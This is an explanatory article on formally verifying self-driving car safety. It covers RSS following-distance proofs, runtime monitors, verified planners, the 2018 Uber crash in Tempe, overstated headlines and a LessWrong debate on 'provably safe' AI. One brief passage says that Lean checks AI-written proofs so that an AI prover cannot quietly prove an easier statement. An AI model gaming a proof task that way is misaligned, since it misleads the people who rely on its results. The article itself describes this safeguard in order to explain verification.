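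That is a good result for a modest proof, but 94.59 per cent is far from 10⁻⁹. It is a lower bound, so the brake may well be much better, but testing could not raise the bound above 99 per cent because the assumption about full braking allows for 1 per cent of failures. The proofs are becoming quicker to write. Vin and colleagues spent significant time writing the brake proofs by hand, whereas the AI tool Claude Code wrote the proofs for a second example, a drone, in a few minutes. Lean checks each proof against a statement that the software generates, so the AI can't prove an easier statement instead.

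All of these percentages apply to a simulator, and Vin and colleagues leave the difference between simulation and reality to future work. Fremont and colleagues ran more than 1,000 simulated tests of a real car's software with a hesitating pedestrian, then repeated selected ones on a track with a dummy. The track runs included unsafe behaviour and one collision, broadly as the simulations had predicted, but the car's path differed significantly from the simulated one. Simulation can therefore find real faults, but a probability measured in simulation may not hold on the road.

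### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was travelling at about 20 m/s, the speed used in the examples above. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes how the software worked. No safety proof of that software is known, but its behaviour would have broken a proof's assumptions in several places.

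The sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. Even within Uber's limits on braking, the car could have stopped in a little over 40 metres. But the software kept changing its classification of her and never identified her as a pedestrian. Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict her path. It treated objects labelled "other" as standing still. A proof assumes that the state contains the correct position and speed of everyone nearby, but the software had her position and kept losing track of her movement. The three kinds of sensor did not help, because their data fed a single classification with no independent vote.

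The software also gave pedestrians no goal unless they were near a crossing. It could have predicted that Herzberg would cross the road only by using her speed, and only if it had kept classifying her as a pedestrian. Limiting predictions in this way would have violated the assumption that the model covers whatever other road users may do. Herzberg was crossing illegally, so a prediction of everything the law allows could also have left out her path. Pek's prediction would have left out the path of the man with the phone if it had been limited to legal behavior.

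According to the trade publication Smart Cities Dive, the software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber had programmed it to delay braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, because the company worried about false alarms. That second belongs in the response time, and adding it to the baseline example raises the safe distance from 62.6 to 105.5 metres, assuming the worst case in which the rear car keeps accelerating.

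After the delay, the software would brake hard only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would alert the operator and slow the car gradually, so the assumption of a guaranteed braking rate would have failed too. The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles per hour (63 km/h). Tempe police calculated that the car could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, about 9 m/s², but Uber had limited braking to 7 m/s². Uber also limited how fast braking could build up, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds, longer than the time left before the collision.

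Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its label changes and to brake as hard as allowed even when braking can't prevent a collision. According to Fortune (2019), Uber told the NTSB that the new version would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact.

Uber's design relied on the operator to handle emergencies, but the software gave no alert when it began to hold back braking. The operator was looking at a phone and looked up about a second before the impact. The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate safety culture among the contributing factors. It also found that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

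## From the proved model to the software in the vehicle

Even if every assumption about brakes, sensors and other drivers held, a car could still crash because its software differs from the controller in the proof. The proved controller is usually a set of permitted commands, calculated exactly and always on time, while the program in the car rounds its numbers and can run late. Several steps separate the proved controller from that program, and each needs its own evidence.

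| Step | What it adds | What still has to be right |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Safety of every permitted command | The description of the car and the traffic |
| Refinement | A controller that picks one command and stays within the proved set | The car must run this controller |
| Compilation | A program that a computer can run | The compiler or interpreter, unless it has its own proof |
| Arithmetic | Limits on rounding errors | The inputs must stay in the range the limits cover |
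| Timing | A longest time for each decision | Measurements on the computer in the vehicle |
| Hardware | The actual execution | Processor, memory and wiring |

### One command instead of many

Strauss and Mitsch, who proved the RSS following rule in KeYmaera X, also took it part of the way to running code. At a safe gap, RSS permits any acceleration between −8 and 3 m/s², but a controller must output a single value. They handle this with refinement. One program refines another if it can reach only states the other can also reach, so a safety theorem that covers every state the general program can reach also covers the refined one.

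Turning the model into a definite program requires deciding which rule applies when the gap exactly equals the safe distance, which acceleration the car takes, how long each cycle lasts and how many cycles there are. In one example, the rear car always accelerates at 3 m/s² when it may drive freely, and the front car always brakes at 8 m/s². The resulting program provably refines the free-driving part of RSS.

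The example also fixes what the front car does, so it describes a simulation of two cars. For software in a real car, the refinement may narrow only that car's own choices, because narrowing the front car's choices would limit the proof to one kind of driver.

Refinement preserves safety but not progress. A controller that always brakes refines RSS too, and never arrives.

### Rounded numbers

Strauss and Mitsch then translate the refined program into Python, turning choices into "if" statements and repetitions into "while" loops. They prove that the Python program can reach only states that the refined model can reach, assuming that Python's numbers are exact real numbers. They point out that interval arithmetic could remove this assumption. Interval arithmetic stores each number as a lower and an upper bound, rounding the lower bound down and the upper bound up, so a car would count its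 gap as safe only if the lower bound of the gap were at least the upper bound of the safe distance.

Python uses 64-bit numbers, so the rounding error is usually tiny. On a map grid that counts metres from the equator, a car near Munich is at about 5.3 million, where neighbouring 64-bit numbers are a nanometre apart. The 32-bit numbers common in small control computers are half a metre apart there, so a gap calculated from two such positions can be wrong by half a metre. In the worst case of the following-distance example, the cars then collide at 2 m/s (7 km/h), although the program follows the proved rule line by line.

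### Checking the model while driving

ModelPlex, a method that Stefan Mitsch and André Platzer published in 2016, builds a runtime monitor from a verified model. Write *x* for the measured quantities before a step and *x*⁺ for the same quantities afterwards. The theorem covers the step if the model has some run that leads from one to the other:

`⟨model⟩ (x = x⁺)`

Nobody can prove this at the design stage, because the values of *x*⁺ are not known yet. ModelPlex does all the logical work it can in advance, reducing the formula to one that contains only arithmetic and comparisons. Software in the car then evaluates this formula using the measured values, without any theorem proving. If the result is true, the theorem covers the new state.

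For the rear car's decisions under RSS, with the example limits, the formula comes down to this, where *d* is the safe distance and *a*⁺ the acceleration the controller has just chosen:

`(gap ≥ d and −8 ≤ a⁺ ≤ 3) or (gap ≤ d and (a⁺ ≤ −4 or (v = 0 and a⁺ = 0)))`

With both cars at 20 m/s and 50 metres apart, *d* is 62.6 metres. If the rear car holds its speed, the formula is false and the monitor raises an alarm, but braking at 4 m/s² passes. The full monitor also checks the front car. The version printed in Strauss and Mitsch's article is missing a minus sign in that check, as is their rule for the front car.

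Strauss and Mitsch tested their monitor in simulation with a faulty rear controller that kept accelerating for one step after it should have started to brake. The monitor raised an alarm at that step, when the proper response would still have prevented a collision. The faulty controller carried on, and the rear car ended up ahead of the front one. They also suggest looking for collisions that happen without a prior alarm, which would mean the model itself is wrong. These are single illustrative runs, so they show how the monitor works but not how often it would catch a fault.

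A monitor can check the car's motion as well as its decisions. Suppose the car approaching the stopped lorry at 20 m/s requests 4 m/s² of braking and gets only 2 on the wet leaves. After a tenth of a second its speed should be 19.6 m/s but is 19.8, so the formula is false. Speed readings are never exact, though, so the model needs a tolerance. If the tolerance is 0.3 m/s, this step passes, and so does every later one, because each check starts from the latest reading. The theorem then has to allow for brakes as weak as 1 m/s² to stay sound, which increases the car's stopping distance from 50 metres to 200.

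### Proofs that reach machine code

VeriPhy, a tool from 2018, compiles a ModelPlex monitor and a fallback action, such as braking, to machine code. It uses interval arithmetic to account for rounding and translates the code through CakeML, a language with a verified compiler. Its output includes a chain of machine-checked proofs that the compiled program does only what the original model permits. The controller that proposes the commands can be any program.

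Its first trial was on a slow robot that moved in a straight line. In *A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots*, Bohrer, Tan and colleagues (2019) used a simulated car that accelerates and steers. A planner gives the car a series of waypoints, each with a position, a curve to follow and a permitted range of speeds. They proved that whenever the car is within a chosen distance of its waypoint, its speed is in the permitted range. Their invariant also keeps the car in a band around the curve. They proved separately that the car can always reach a waypoint that lies ahead of it, which rules out a controller that stays safe only by getting stuck.

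The safety proof took 279 manual steps and 53,883 automatic steps in KeYmaera X. The proof about reaching the waypoint took 589 manual steps and 225,607 automatic ones. Braking rates, delays and tolerances are symbols in these proofs, so an engineer can use the values for another vehicle of the same kind without redoing the proofs.

The monitor was tested in the driving simulator AirSim with a tolerance of one metre. The table shows how often the monitor found a decision or a movement that the model does not allow. The automatic controllers in these tests steer in proportion to how far the car is off its path.

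| Course | Driver | Average speed | Decisions outside the model | Motion outside the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangle | Slowest controller | 6.3 m/s | 0.1% | 8% |
| Rectangle | Fastest controller | 12.6 m/s | 0.2% | 14% |
| Rectangle | Human | 9.9 m/s | 1.1% | 41% |
| Tight turns | Slowest controller | 4.0 m/s | 1.0% | 4% |
| Tight turns | Fastest controller | 4.7 m/s | 4.7% | 11% |
| Tight turns | Human | 9.7 m/s | 3.6% | 21% |
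| Wide, fast curves | Slowest and fastest controller | 29.5 m/s | 0.2% | 66% |
| Wide, fast curves | Human | 28.9 m/s | 0.3% | 48% |

The car never broke the safety condition. A cruder controller that only switched between hard left and hard right could not finish the fast course.

Bohrer and colleagues conclude that the formal guarantees apply most of the time, but this is true of their controllers only on the two slower courses. On the fast course, the car's motion was outside the model in two thirds of the checks, so no theorem covered most of that drive. The fallback is supposed to brake when this happens. A car that braked hard in two thirds of its control cycles could not have averaged 106 km/h, so the monitor probably only recorded the failures in those runs.

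The chain of proofs also takes the sensor readings and the plan as given. The formal guarantee assumes perfect sensing, though a larger tolerance could allow for a bounded error. The planner must choose waypoints that keep the car clear of obstacles, and the proofs do not check that it does.

### A motion planner in Isabelle

VeriPhy leaves the planner unproved, but Rizaldi, Immler and colleagues verified one in *A Formally Verified Motion Planner for Autonomous Vehicles*. They state that its correctness depends only on whether the models of the car and its surroundings are valid.

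The planner joins short manoeuvres together. The example uses three (go straight, turn left, turn right), each lasting a second. For each one, verified code calculates a set containing every state the car might pass through, given some uncertainty about where it starts. A sequence is safe if none of these sets touches an obstacle or the edge of the road and each manoeuvre ends in states from which the next may begin. The planner searches sequences of up to ten manoeuvres.

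Rounding cannot make the result unsound, because every calculation returns a set that contains the exact answer and rounding errors only make the set larger. MATLAB designs the steering and acceleration for each manoeuvre, outside the proof assistant. Isabelle then independently calculates where these inputs could take the car, so a poor design could produce a poor manoeuvre but should not make the proof false.

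"Avoid the obstacle" is harder to formalise for a set of possible positions than for a single position. A single position avoids the obstacle if it is not in it. For a set, "in the obstacle" naturally means that the whole set is inside, so negating it requires only that some of the set be outside. A car could satisfy that condition while some of its possible positions were in the middle of the obstacle. Rizaldi and colleagues therefore gave every condition a positive and a negative form, and the negative form requires that the set and the obstacle have no point in common.

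They ran the planner on one scene, where a car travelling at 20 m/s must avoid a stationary 16-metre obstacle centred 50 metres ahead. It returned a five-second plan: left, right, straight, right, straight. They present this as evidence that the code runs, and do not establish how well it would handle other scenes. Their correctness claim is also slightly too strong because, by their own account, they rely on Isabelle's code generator and assume that the hardware carries out the steering correctly. VeriPhy's compilation proofs remove the need to rely on the code generator.

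### A collision-avoidance function with a certificate

Certifiers have accepted a proof of this kind for driverless trucks that move goods around factories, though not for a car. *Guaranteeing Functional Safety* (Täubig, Frese and colleagues, 2012) describes a C function that calculates a safety zone from the truck's speed and turning rate. The zone is the floor area the truck would cover if it drove on for its reaction time and then braked to a stop. If a laser scanner detects anything in the zone, the truck stops. The function takes speed and turning rate as ranges to allow for measurement error.

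They specified in Isabelle that no point of the truck leaves the zone while it brakes, and proved this for the core of the C code. The other parts rest on different evidence:

| Part | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Area covered while braking | Isabelle proof of the C code |
| Formula for the braking distance | Written proof from assumptions about the brakes, and an Isabelle proof that the code matches the formula |
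| Conversion of the zone for the scanner, and the main function | Written proof and tests |
| Rounding and overflow | Tests |
| Compiler, hardware, timing and installation | Left to the company that builds the truck |

The project team proved 29 of the 39 C functions in Isabelle. They agreed with the certifier to leave some of the rest unproved because time was running out. To test rounding, they compared the code with a copy that used 64-bit numbers. They set the permitted error at one millimetre per metre and enlarged the zone to match. They considered it extremely difficult to prove hard limits on the rounding error.

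The certifier, TÜV Süd Rail, confirmed that the software's development met the standard IEC 61508-3 at safety integrity level 3, the highest level used for workplace safety and one above what such trucks normally need. In its letter, it stated that there are "no safety related objections" to using the software to calculate safety zones. The letter doesn't cover any complete vehicle, including the project's small demonstrator.

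The certificate would not apply on a road. The certifier accepted the assumption that obstacles stand still, as is normal for factories, where workers are not expected to step deliberately into a truck's path. On roads, drivers and pedestrians often move into each other's paths.

### A simple controller that overrides a complex one

The software that drives a car is far larger than 39 functions, and much of it is learned. The Simplex architecture, from the 1990s, avoids having to prove that software correct. A complex controller drives, and a simple, well-verified one takes over before the system reaches a state the simple one could not recover from. The Boeing 777 uses the same principle, flying with a sophisticated controller but also carrying a second one based on the control laws of the older 747.

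Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian (2022), in *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic*, proved a version for driving in one lane, in which a safety controller overrides the nominal one whenever its request could leave the car unable to stop before a critical position. In KeYmaera X, the nominal controller is just this:

`a := *; ?(−a_min ≤ a ≤ a_max)`

The model allows the controller to choose any number between two limits, so the theorem holds for every program that stays within them, including a neural network. An engineer can retrain the network without changing the proof.

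The work also turned up a subtle error. A cautious safety controller assumes the car will accelerate as hard as possible until the next decision. A less cautious one uses the acceleration that the nominal controller has requested, which lets the car drive closer. But the obvious formula for this is wrong if the car would stop before the next decision. For example, suppose a car travelling at 2 m/s makes a decision once a second. The critical position is 0.6 metres ahead, the nominal controller requests braking at 3 m/s², and full braking is 8 m/s². The formula gives a stopping distance of 0.56 metres, so the safety controller accepts the request, but the car needs 0.67 metres and overshoots by 7 centimetres. KeYmaera X rejects the formula because the model lets the motion end at any moment. If the model counted only full cycles, the faulty version would have a valid proof.

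After the formula was corrected, a proof showed that the less cautious controller never intervenes earlier than either of two alternatives, whatever the speeds and braking rates. Simulations could compare the designs only in selected cases.

The proof depends on assumptions about the rest of the car, which Selvaraj and colleagues turn into requirements for the other modules. The software that interprets the traffic must report a critical position far enough away for the car to stop. If a child runs out close in front of the car, the software can meet this requirement only by reporting her further away than she is. In practice, the requirement limits where the car may drive and determines how far its sensors must reach. The module that controls the brakes must deliver exactly the acceleration requested, but Selvaraj and colleagues concede that real systems often fail to do this.

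### Evidence with every command

An override controller still needs to know what is on the road, and it usually relies on the same perception software as the main controller. Jackson, Richmond and colleagues (2021) argue in *Certified Control* that giving the override controller its own perception doesn't solve the problem, because it can't be simple enough to verify while also stepping in only when necessary and preventing collisions in a wide range of ordinary conditions. A simple controller that treats snowflakes as obstacles stops the car for no reason, one that ignores scattered laser returns may miss a motorcycle, and one that can tell snow from a motorcycle is too complicated to verify.

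In this design, the main controller sends the monitor a certificate with each proposed action, containing the action and a selection of sensor readings that support it. The sensors sign their readings digitally, so the controller can choose among them but can't invent any. Checking this evidence is easy, though finding it may take elaborate software.

In the researchers' main example, the car's controller proposes to keep driving through snow. It filters out the returns from snowflakes and submits the remaining laser points to the monitor. A beam that reflects from something 40 metres away has hit nothing nearer. The monitor checks that every point is beyond the car's stopping distance, that the points reach the edges of the lane, and that no gap between neighbouring points exceeds set limits on width and height. Any obstacle within the stopping distance that is both wider and taller than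 those limits would have blocked at least one beam. The researchers checked this argument with an automatic solver for up to 100 points and proved the monitor's code correct by hand.

The tests used a one-tenth-scale model car, with confetti for snow. The monitor let the car drive on through the confetti when the way was clear. In another test, a deliberately altered controller wrongly filtered out fallen branches, represented by plastic cables. The missing points left gaps that were too large, so the monitor rejected the certificate.

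The monitor has 32 lines of code, and the controller functions that prepare the certificate have 2,162. Only 98 of the controller's lines are specific to the task, and the rest come from two general-purpose libraries. The comparison is still fair, because anyone verifying the controller would have to verify the libraries too, and real perception software is much larger.

The certificate doesn't cover every hazard. The monitor can miss a tall, thin pole that fits between the points. It can't distinguish a paper bag from a rock, and it doesn't consider whether something outside the lane is about to enter it. Finding the lane is a separate task with its own certificate, which Jackson and colleagues had not yet verified. If a bug in the controller leaves a safe action without a valid certificate, the car stops unnecessarily, which they admit is a problem when stopping is itself risky.

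### When an alarm comes too late

All these arrangements depend on what the sensors report. If the sensors miss the stopped lorry, the measured gap is large, every decision passes its check, and the car's motion matches the model until the crash. Signing the readings doesn't help when an object is outside the sensors' view. In the Cruise crash, a certificate based on laser points ahead of the taxi would probably have let it drive off, because the woman was underneath it.

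An alarm is also useful only while a safe action is still possible. On the wet leaves, the car begins to brake 55 metres from the lorry. Even if a perfect monitor detects the weak braking after a tenth of a second, the gap is by then 53 metres and the car needs 98 metres to stop. The alarm doesn't help because the fallback is to brake and the car is already braking.

ModelPlex has the same limit. If the controller's decision violates the model, the alarm comes before the command takes effect, and the fallback is proved safe. If the car's motion violates it, the assumptions behind the fallback may also have failed, and Bohrer and colleagues say that braking then lacks the strong guarantee. Some of these alarms could come earlier if the car checked its assumptions before relying on them, for example by using weather data to increase its gap. A light brake test would not be enough, since a road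 that allows only 2 m/s² of braking would still pass a test at 1 m/s².

### The price of proving code

Proving code correct takes so much labour that engineers have rarely done it. The C compiler CompCert took about 3 person-years and the operating-system core seL4 about 20, according to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026). Jackson and colleagues put seL4 at 25 to 30 person-years, for about 10,000 lines of code and 200,000 lines of proof. Täubig and colleagues spent about 30 person-months on their 2,800 lines, including the documents for the certifier but not the time to build their verification tool. They asked industrial project managers how much labour the same job would take with conventional methods, and the two who answered estimated 12 and 87 person-months. Two estimates are weak evidence, but they suggest that a proof replaces enough testing to offset part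 of the labour it requires.

Language models are now reducing the labour of verifying code. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes software that translates cryptographic programs already in use from the language Rust into Lean. Two AI provers, Aristotle and Aleph, then prove that the code matches its mathematical specification. Lean checks every proof, so nobody has to trust the AI. Yao (2026) also found, in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, that language models speed up verification, but that as of May 2026 verified code was still too expensive for most production software.

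Cryptography suits this method well because mathematics defines exactly what the code should calculate and libraries of specifications already exist. The arithmetic in a braking rule is no harder, and AI provers could plausibly do much of the work that Täubig and colleagues did by hand, and perhaps prove the rounding limits that the team could only test. People would still have to write the specification, choose the braking rates, and trust the translation from the programming language into the proof assistant. A mistake in that translation produces a correct proof about a different program.

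## What titles claim and what the theorems state

Writers can also drop a theorem's conditions when they restate it in ordinary language, first in an abstract, then in a title and then in a headline. The table compares the titles of five papers with the theorems in those papers.

| Title | Statement proved | Main assumptions | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loos and colleagues, 2011: *Adaptive Cruise Control: Hybrid, Distributed, and Now Formally Verified* | Cars that start with enough room never collide, on any number of lanes | Every car runs the same controller, gets accurate data in time and enters a lane only where there is room | Bends, sensor errors, steering |
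| Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues, 2017: *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* | If every car always responds properly, no cars collide on a road whose lanes share one geometry | Everyone keeps within the limits on braking and acceleration, and all measurements are right | Road users who break the rules |
| Pek and colleagues, 2020: *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* | A car that always keeps a verified fail-safe trajectory stays clear of every place others can legally reach | Others obey traffic law as the group formalised it, and measurement errors stay within bounds | Illegal behaviour |
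| Bozga and Sifakis, 2024: *Compositionally Safe Construction of Autonomous Driving Systems* | A car that drives safely in three types of situation is safe for the whole journey | Perception is correct, others obey traffic rules, and timing conditions hold between situations | Pedestrians, perception errors |
| Ghalan and colleagues, 2026: *Testing Between the Test Cases: Proving End-to-End Steering ...* | A network's average steering change over a lap stays within a limit, whatever the mix of fog strengths | Real fog looks like a blend of two simulator images | Other traffic, speed control, real roads |

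### Limits that the headline leaves out

The 2011 cruise-control proof got the most exaggerated press. In Carnegie Mellon University's press release, *Carnegie Mellon Methods Keep Bugs Out Of Software For Self-Driving Cars* (2011), André Platzer, one of the proof's three authors, cautioned that it applied only to straight highway, a major limitation, and that any real system would be more complicated than the model. A technology blog nevertheless wrote that the software "provably cannot cause an accident".

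The blog also got the method wrong. It described the work as a simulation that began with two cars and was gradually expanded, in which the software avoided an accident every time. This overstates the result, because the proof was about a model and not any car's software, but it also understates it, because the proof covered every possible run of that model, which no simulation can do.

On the project's web page, *Case Study*, the researchers wrote that some reports had "exaggerated the results of our research". Their own wording wasn't entirely careful either. The same page has the heading "How to Prove Your Car Correct", and the paper's abstract claims collision freedom for any number of cars "driving on a street" without mentioning that the street must be straight, a condition that appears in the body of the paper.

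RSS had a similar reception. Intel, which owned Mobileye, headed its 2017 press release "Intel and Mobileye Offer Formula to Prove Safety of Autonomous Vehicles". The text below claimed only that a car would not cause accidents "for which it can be blamed". FutureFive New Zealand's *Intel proves that autonomous vehicles are safe* (2017) repeated that sentence almost word for word, but its headline presented a proposed formula as a finished result about vehicles. The Drive's *Intel wants to use math to prove self driving cars are safe* described the claim better, explaining that RSS is more about cars not causing crashes than about eliminating crashes.

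The RSS paper states most of its limits plainly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues write that if the front car brakes harder than assumed, "the inductive proof breaks and there might be an accident". They use "utopia" first for a car that is never in an accident, which they call infeasible, and later for a road where everyone follows the rules, which they call possible. In the introduction, they go further than their evidence by saying that the sensing method "guarantees" a fatality rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour after about 10⁵ hours of recordings, which holds only if the sensors' failures are nearly independent.

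Bozga and Sifakis promise safety in their abstract "for any possible scenario" under some easily checked conditions, which concern the change from one type of situation to the next. They state the larger assumptions, correct perception and law-abiding traffic, in the introduction. There they also distinguish their proof that safe policies for the three types of situation combine into safe driving from the question of whether those policies suffice for every circumstance a car can meet, which they analyze informally.

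Ghalan and colleagues are the most explicit of the five about the limits of their work. They say that "certified" has no regulatory meaning in their paper, that all their evidence comes from a simulator, and that some of their certificates are vacuous. Only the title might mislead, because "proving end-to-end steering" suggests that the car stays in its lane, but the theorem bounds an average.

### The dispute over "provably safe" cars

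In 2024 David Manheim, who works on AI safety, started an argument on the forum LessWrong with a post now called *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars [Modulo Assumptions]*. He was answering sceptics of "provably safe AI", the idea that developers should prove that an AI system meets a safety specification. The sceptics thought such proofs were of little use for systems that act in a messy physical world. Manheim offered driving as a counterexample, but said he was making no claim about AI in general.

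His plan starts with an operating-system core that is provably free of certain errors. Reliability engineers would estimate how often the sensors and mechanical parts fail. RSS would define how to drive without causing accidents. A neural network could do the driving, as long as simple, proved code blocked any command that broke the rules. Verified versions of several of these parts exist, so the plan's list of components is reasonable.

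Manheim wrote that under RSS, if the other cars followed the rules, a car would only have accidents if its sensors were wrong. A critic, whom he addresses as Oliver, called this "a total misrepresentation" and said that RSS didn't mention pedestrians and that its definitions were hilariously oversimplified. Accidents could also happen if the road was more slippery than the car estimated, the software misread the road layout, or an obstruction forced cars off the marked road.

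The critic was wrong about pedestrians. The RSS paper discusses them, and another commenter found a passage about children near a school in an archived copy of the RSS website. But he was right about slippery roads, because a car on wet leaves can hit a stopped lorry even if its sensors are perfect and everyone else follows the rules.

His next objection was better. RSS proves that no accidents occur "in an extremely simplified toy world", he wrote, and the central question for provably safe AI is whether such results carry over to real roads. Every engineering calculation simplifies, so "toy world" isn't much of a criticism by itself. The following-distance theorem also holds for any values of its four numbers, so engineers can choose values that cover more real roads. But the objection does weaken Manheim's plan, which leaves the rest to reliability engineering and treats that as largely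 solved. That assumption is fair for brakes but much less so for sensors, because showing that several sensing systems fail independently can take as much data as testing the whole system.

Manheim replied that he had written about not *causing* accidents, and that the critic had turned this into a claim that none would happen. The critic pointed out that the disputed sentence said "have", not "cause". Manheim conceded this, changed the word, and added exceptions for pedestrians who jump into the road, other illegal acts, and events such as meteors and lightning strikes. The edit removes a falsehood, but the sentence is still too strong. The car on wet leaves causes its crash in any ordinary sense, even though its sensors work.

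Manheim defended the narrower claim by arguing that if a system is safe only when no harm can occur around it, the only safe AI is a "universal dictator" that controls every outcome. That is a good answer to anyone who demands zero accidents, but the critic wanted only a car that allows for what pedestrians really do. He thought RSS was compatible with "driving extremely recklessly" near pedestrians if its assumptions about them were false. This goes too far for a residential street, where RSS requires a car to be able to stop short of a pedestrian. It is closer to the truth beside a row of parked cars, where RSS also demands care but lets the car assume that hidden pedestrians move no faster than a set limit, which a running child could exceed.

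One commenter doubted that anyone could say what "causing" means. A saboteur who pours oil on the road is at fault, but it is less clear who is at fault if a lorry tips over by accident or the city fails to salt an icy street. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) settles such cases by definition, which makes the proof possible but also makes "cause" narrower in the theorem than in a title.

The other commenter doubted the proved code that blocks bad commands, and thought it would either restrict the car too much to drive well or let through commands that nobody could prove safe. Manheim answered that a car staying in its lane mostly has to limit its speed, which is easy to check. The Munich tests partly support him, because the safety layer there rejected only 1.6 per cent of a human driver's plans. But it achieved this by assuming that everyone else obeys the law, so the commenter was right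 that the guarantee involves a trade-off.

Tom Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher, made the most careful objection. He described Manheim's approach as standard safety engineering, which starts from known hazards and component failure rates. Perception is harder because the software must also estimate its own uncertainty. Dietterich considers this solved for scenes like those in the training data. But he believes nobody can guarantee that the software would detect when something is unlike anything in that data, or that it would predict what toddlers, kangaroos or riders of some newly invented vehicle will do. He concluded that safety in an open world cannot be proved.

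Manheim agreed with this in general but thought his narrow claim still held. He compared it to software security, where code without exploitable bugs is worth having even though it doesn't stop criminals from tricking people.

Dietterich is right that no proof covers the unforeseen, but a car can manage with less recognition than his examples suggest. It doesn't have to know that something is a kangaroo to stop for it. If the software treats every solid object as able to move in any direction up to some speed, the proof can assume only that the sensors register every solid object and that none moves faster than the limit, instead of assuming that the car recognises everything. The car has to drive more slowly as a result. The weaker assumption can still fail, as it did for the woman under the Cruise taxi.

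Dietterich then suggested calling the field "provable safety modulo assumptions", where "modulo" means "apart from". Researchers would list their assumptions and measure progress by how much they could reduce them. Manheim liked this and changed the title of his post. One participant had made a similar suggestion when the original term was coined, and observed that the longer phrase "isn't very short and catchy".

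The new title is more accurate, but it would fit every theorem in the table equally well, including the vacuous certificates. Readers also can't compare theorems by counting their assumptions, because the single assumption that perception is correct covers more possible failures than all four numbers in the RSS formula.

### How much a proof depends on its assumptions

A reader can find out how much a particular proof depends on its assumptions in five steps:

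1. List every assumption, including those hidden in definitions.
2. Describe one realistic situation in which all of them hold.
3. Remove one assumption at a time and check whether the proof still works.
4. Where it fails, search for a counterexample with actual numbers.
5. For each assumption, ask who would notice on the road that it was false, and how soon.

Loos and colleagues' motorway theorem is a good test case. As in the worked proof, cars accelerate at up to 3 m/s², brake at 4 to 8 m/s² when they have to, and react within a second.

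The theorem's assumptions are in several places. Its opening condition requires each car to start safely behind the next. Tests inside the model keep accelerations within the limits and let a car enter a lane only where there is room. Conditions on the motion rule out reversing and long gaps between decisions. Other assumptions never appear as separate formulas. Each car is a point on a straight lane, its acceleration changes instantly, and its controller always has the identity and speed of the car directly ahead. Automatic lists miss some of these assumptions. Lean, for example, can print the axioms a theorem uses, but the printout omits simplifications built into the definitions.

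Three cars driving along a straight lane at 20 m/s, 70 metres apart, satisfy all the formulas if the stationary car that the model puts at the end of the lane is, for example, a kilometre ahead. The assumptions therefore don't contradict each other. But no real situation satisfies every assumption, because real cars have length and their brakes take time to act. The theorem applies to real cars only after someone adds margins. Loos and colleagues suggest one, which is to add the car's length to the follower's position.

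The next table shows the remaining steps (removing, searching and asking who checks) for six assumptions. Both cars start at 20 m/s. Unless the row gives another gap, they are 62.6 metres apart and the rest of the worst case applies.

| Assumption removed | Counterexample | Who would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Cars start with enough room | At a gap of 15 metres the leader brakes fully, the follower brakes at once, and they collide at 8.9 m/s | The follower, from its own measurements |
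| Cars have no length | The two points only just touch, so a follower 4.5 metres long has already hit the leader at 6 m/s | The engineer, when building the model |
| Brakes act at once | Braking takes 0.4 seconds to build up, and the follower hits the leader at 8 m/s | Engineers on a test track |
| The leader brakes at 8 m/s² at most | It brakes at 10 m/s², and the follower hits it at 6.3 m/s | Nobody, until it happens |
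| The follower knows which car is its leader | The real leader, 30 metres ahead, brakes fully while the follower watches a car in the next lane and accelerates for another second. They collide at 16 m/s | Nobody, unless a second sensor disagrees |
| Cars enter a lane only where there is room | A newcomer 26 metres ahead brakes fully, and the follower hits it at 17 m/s | The follower, once the newcomer is there |

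Some of these are easy to fix. If engineers count the 0.4 seconds as reaction time, the required gap grows from 62.6 to 79 metres and the theorem covers the slower brakes. The assumptions in the fourth and fifth rows are more worrying because the follower can't check them before relying on them, so they need the most cautious values and the most road data.

The theorem requires every car on the motorway to run the verified controller, but the two-car proof lets the leader choose any acceleration between the limits. The follower therefore stays safe behind a leader that runs different software or has a human driver, and the requirement only protects a car from the one behind it. The theorem thus contains a smaller claim, that a car with this controller doesn't hit the car in front, provided that car brakes within the limit and nobody cuts in too closely. This claim suits real traffic much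 better, but none of the headlines mentioned it.

The straight-road assumption, which Platzer called the major limitation, is probably not the most serious one. The two-car argument uses only distance along the lane, which is also well defined on a bend. A bend changes how hard the car can brake and how far ahead it can detect the car in front, but the theorem already has assumptions about both.

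Failing to find a counterexample is weaker evidence than finding one. An assumption is unnecessary only if someone repeats the proof without it.

### Specifications written by machines

Much of this work is checking whether a formal specification means what its author intended. Language models now write both specifications and proofs, so it matters how often they get the specifications right.

Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026), in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, audited CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems for the proof assistant Lean. Each problem has an English description and a formal specification written by a person. An AI system must write its own specification from the English and prove it equivalent to the person's, then write a program and prove that the program meets the person's specification. Sosso and colleagues ran three AI systems on the problems and found that 80 of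 the 161 human-written specifications were arguably wrong. CLEVER's creators reviewed the findings and accepted all of them.

Mistakes in writing Lean caused 48 of the 80 cases. The most common was to write "P and Q" where the author meant "if P, then Q". In a driving specification, "if the gap is too small, the car brakes" would become "the gap is too small and the car brakes", which no car on an empty road could satisfy. In an assumption about other cars, the same mistake would exclude every situation with a safe gap, and a proof assistant would still accept the resulting theorem.

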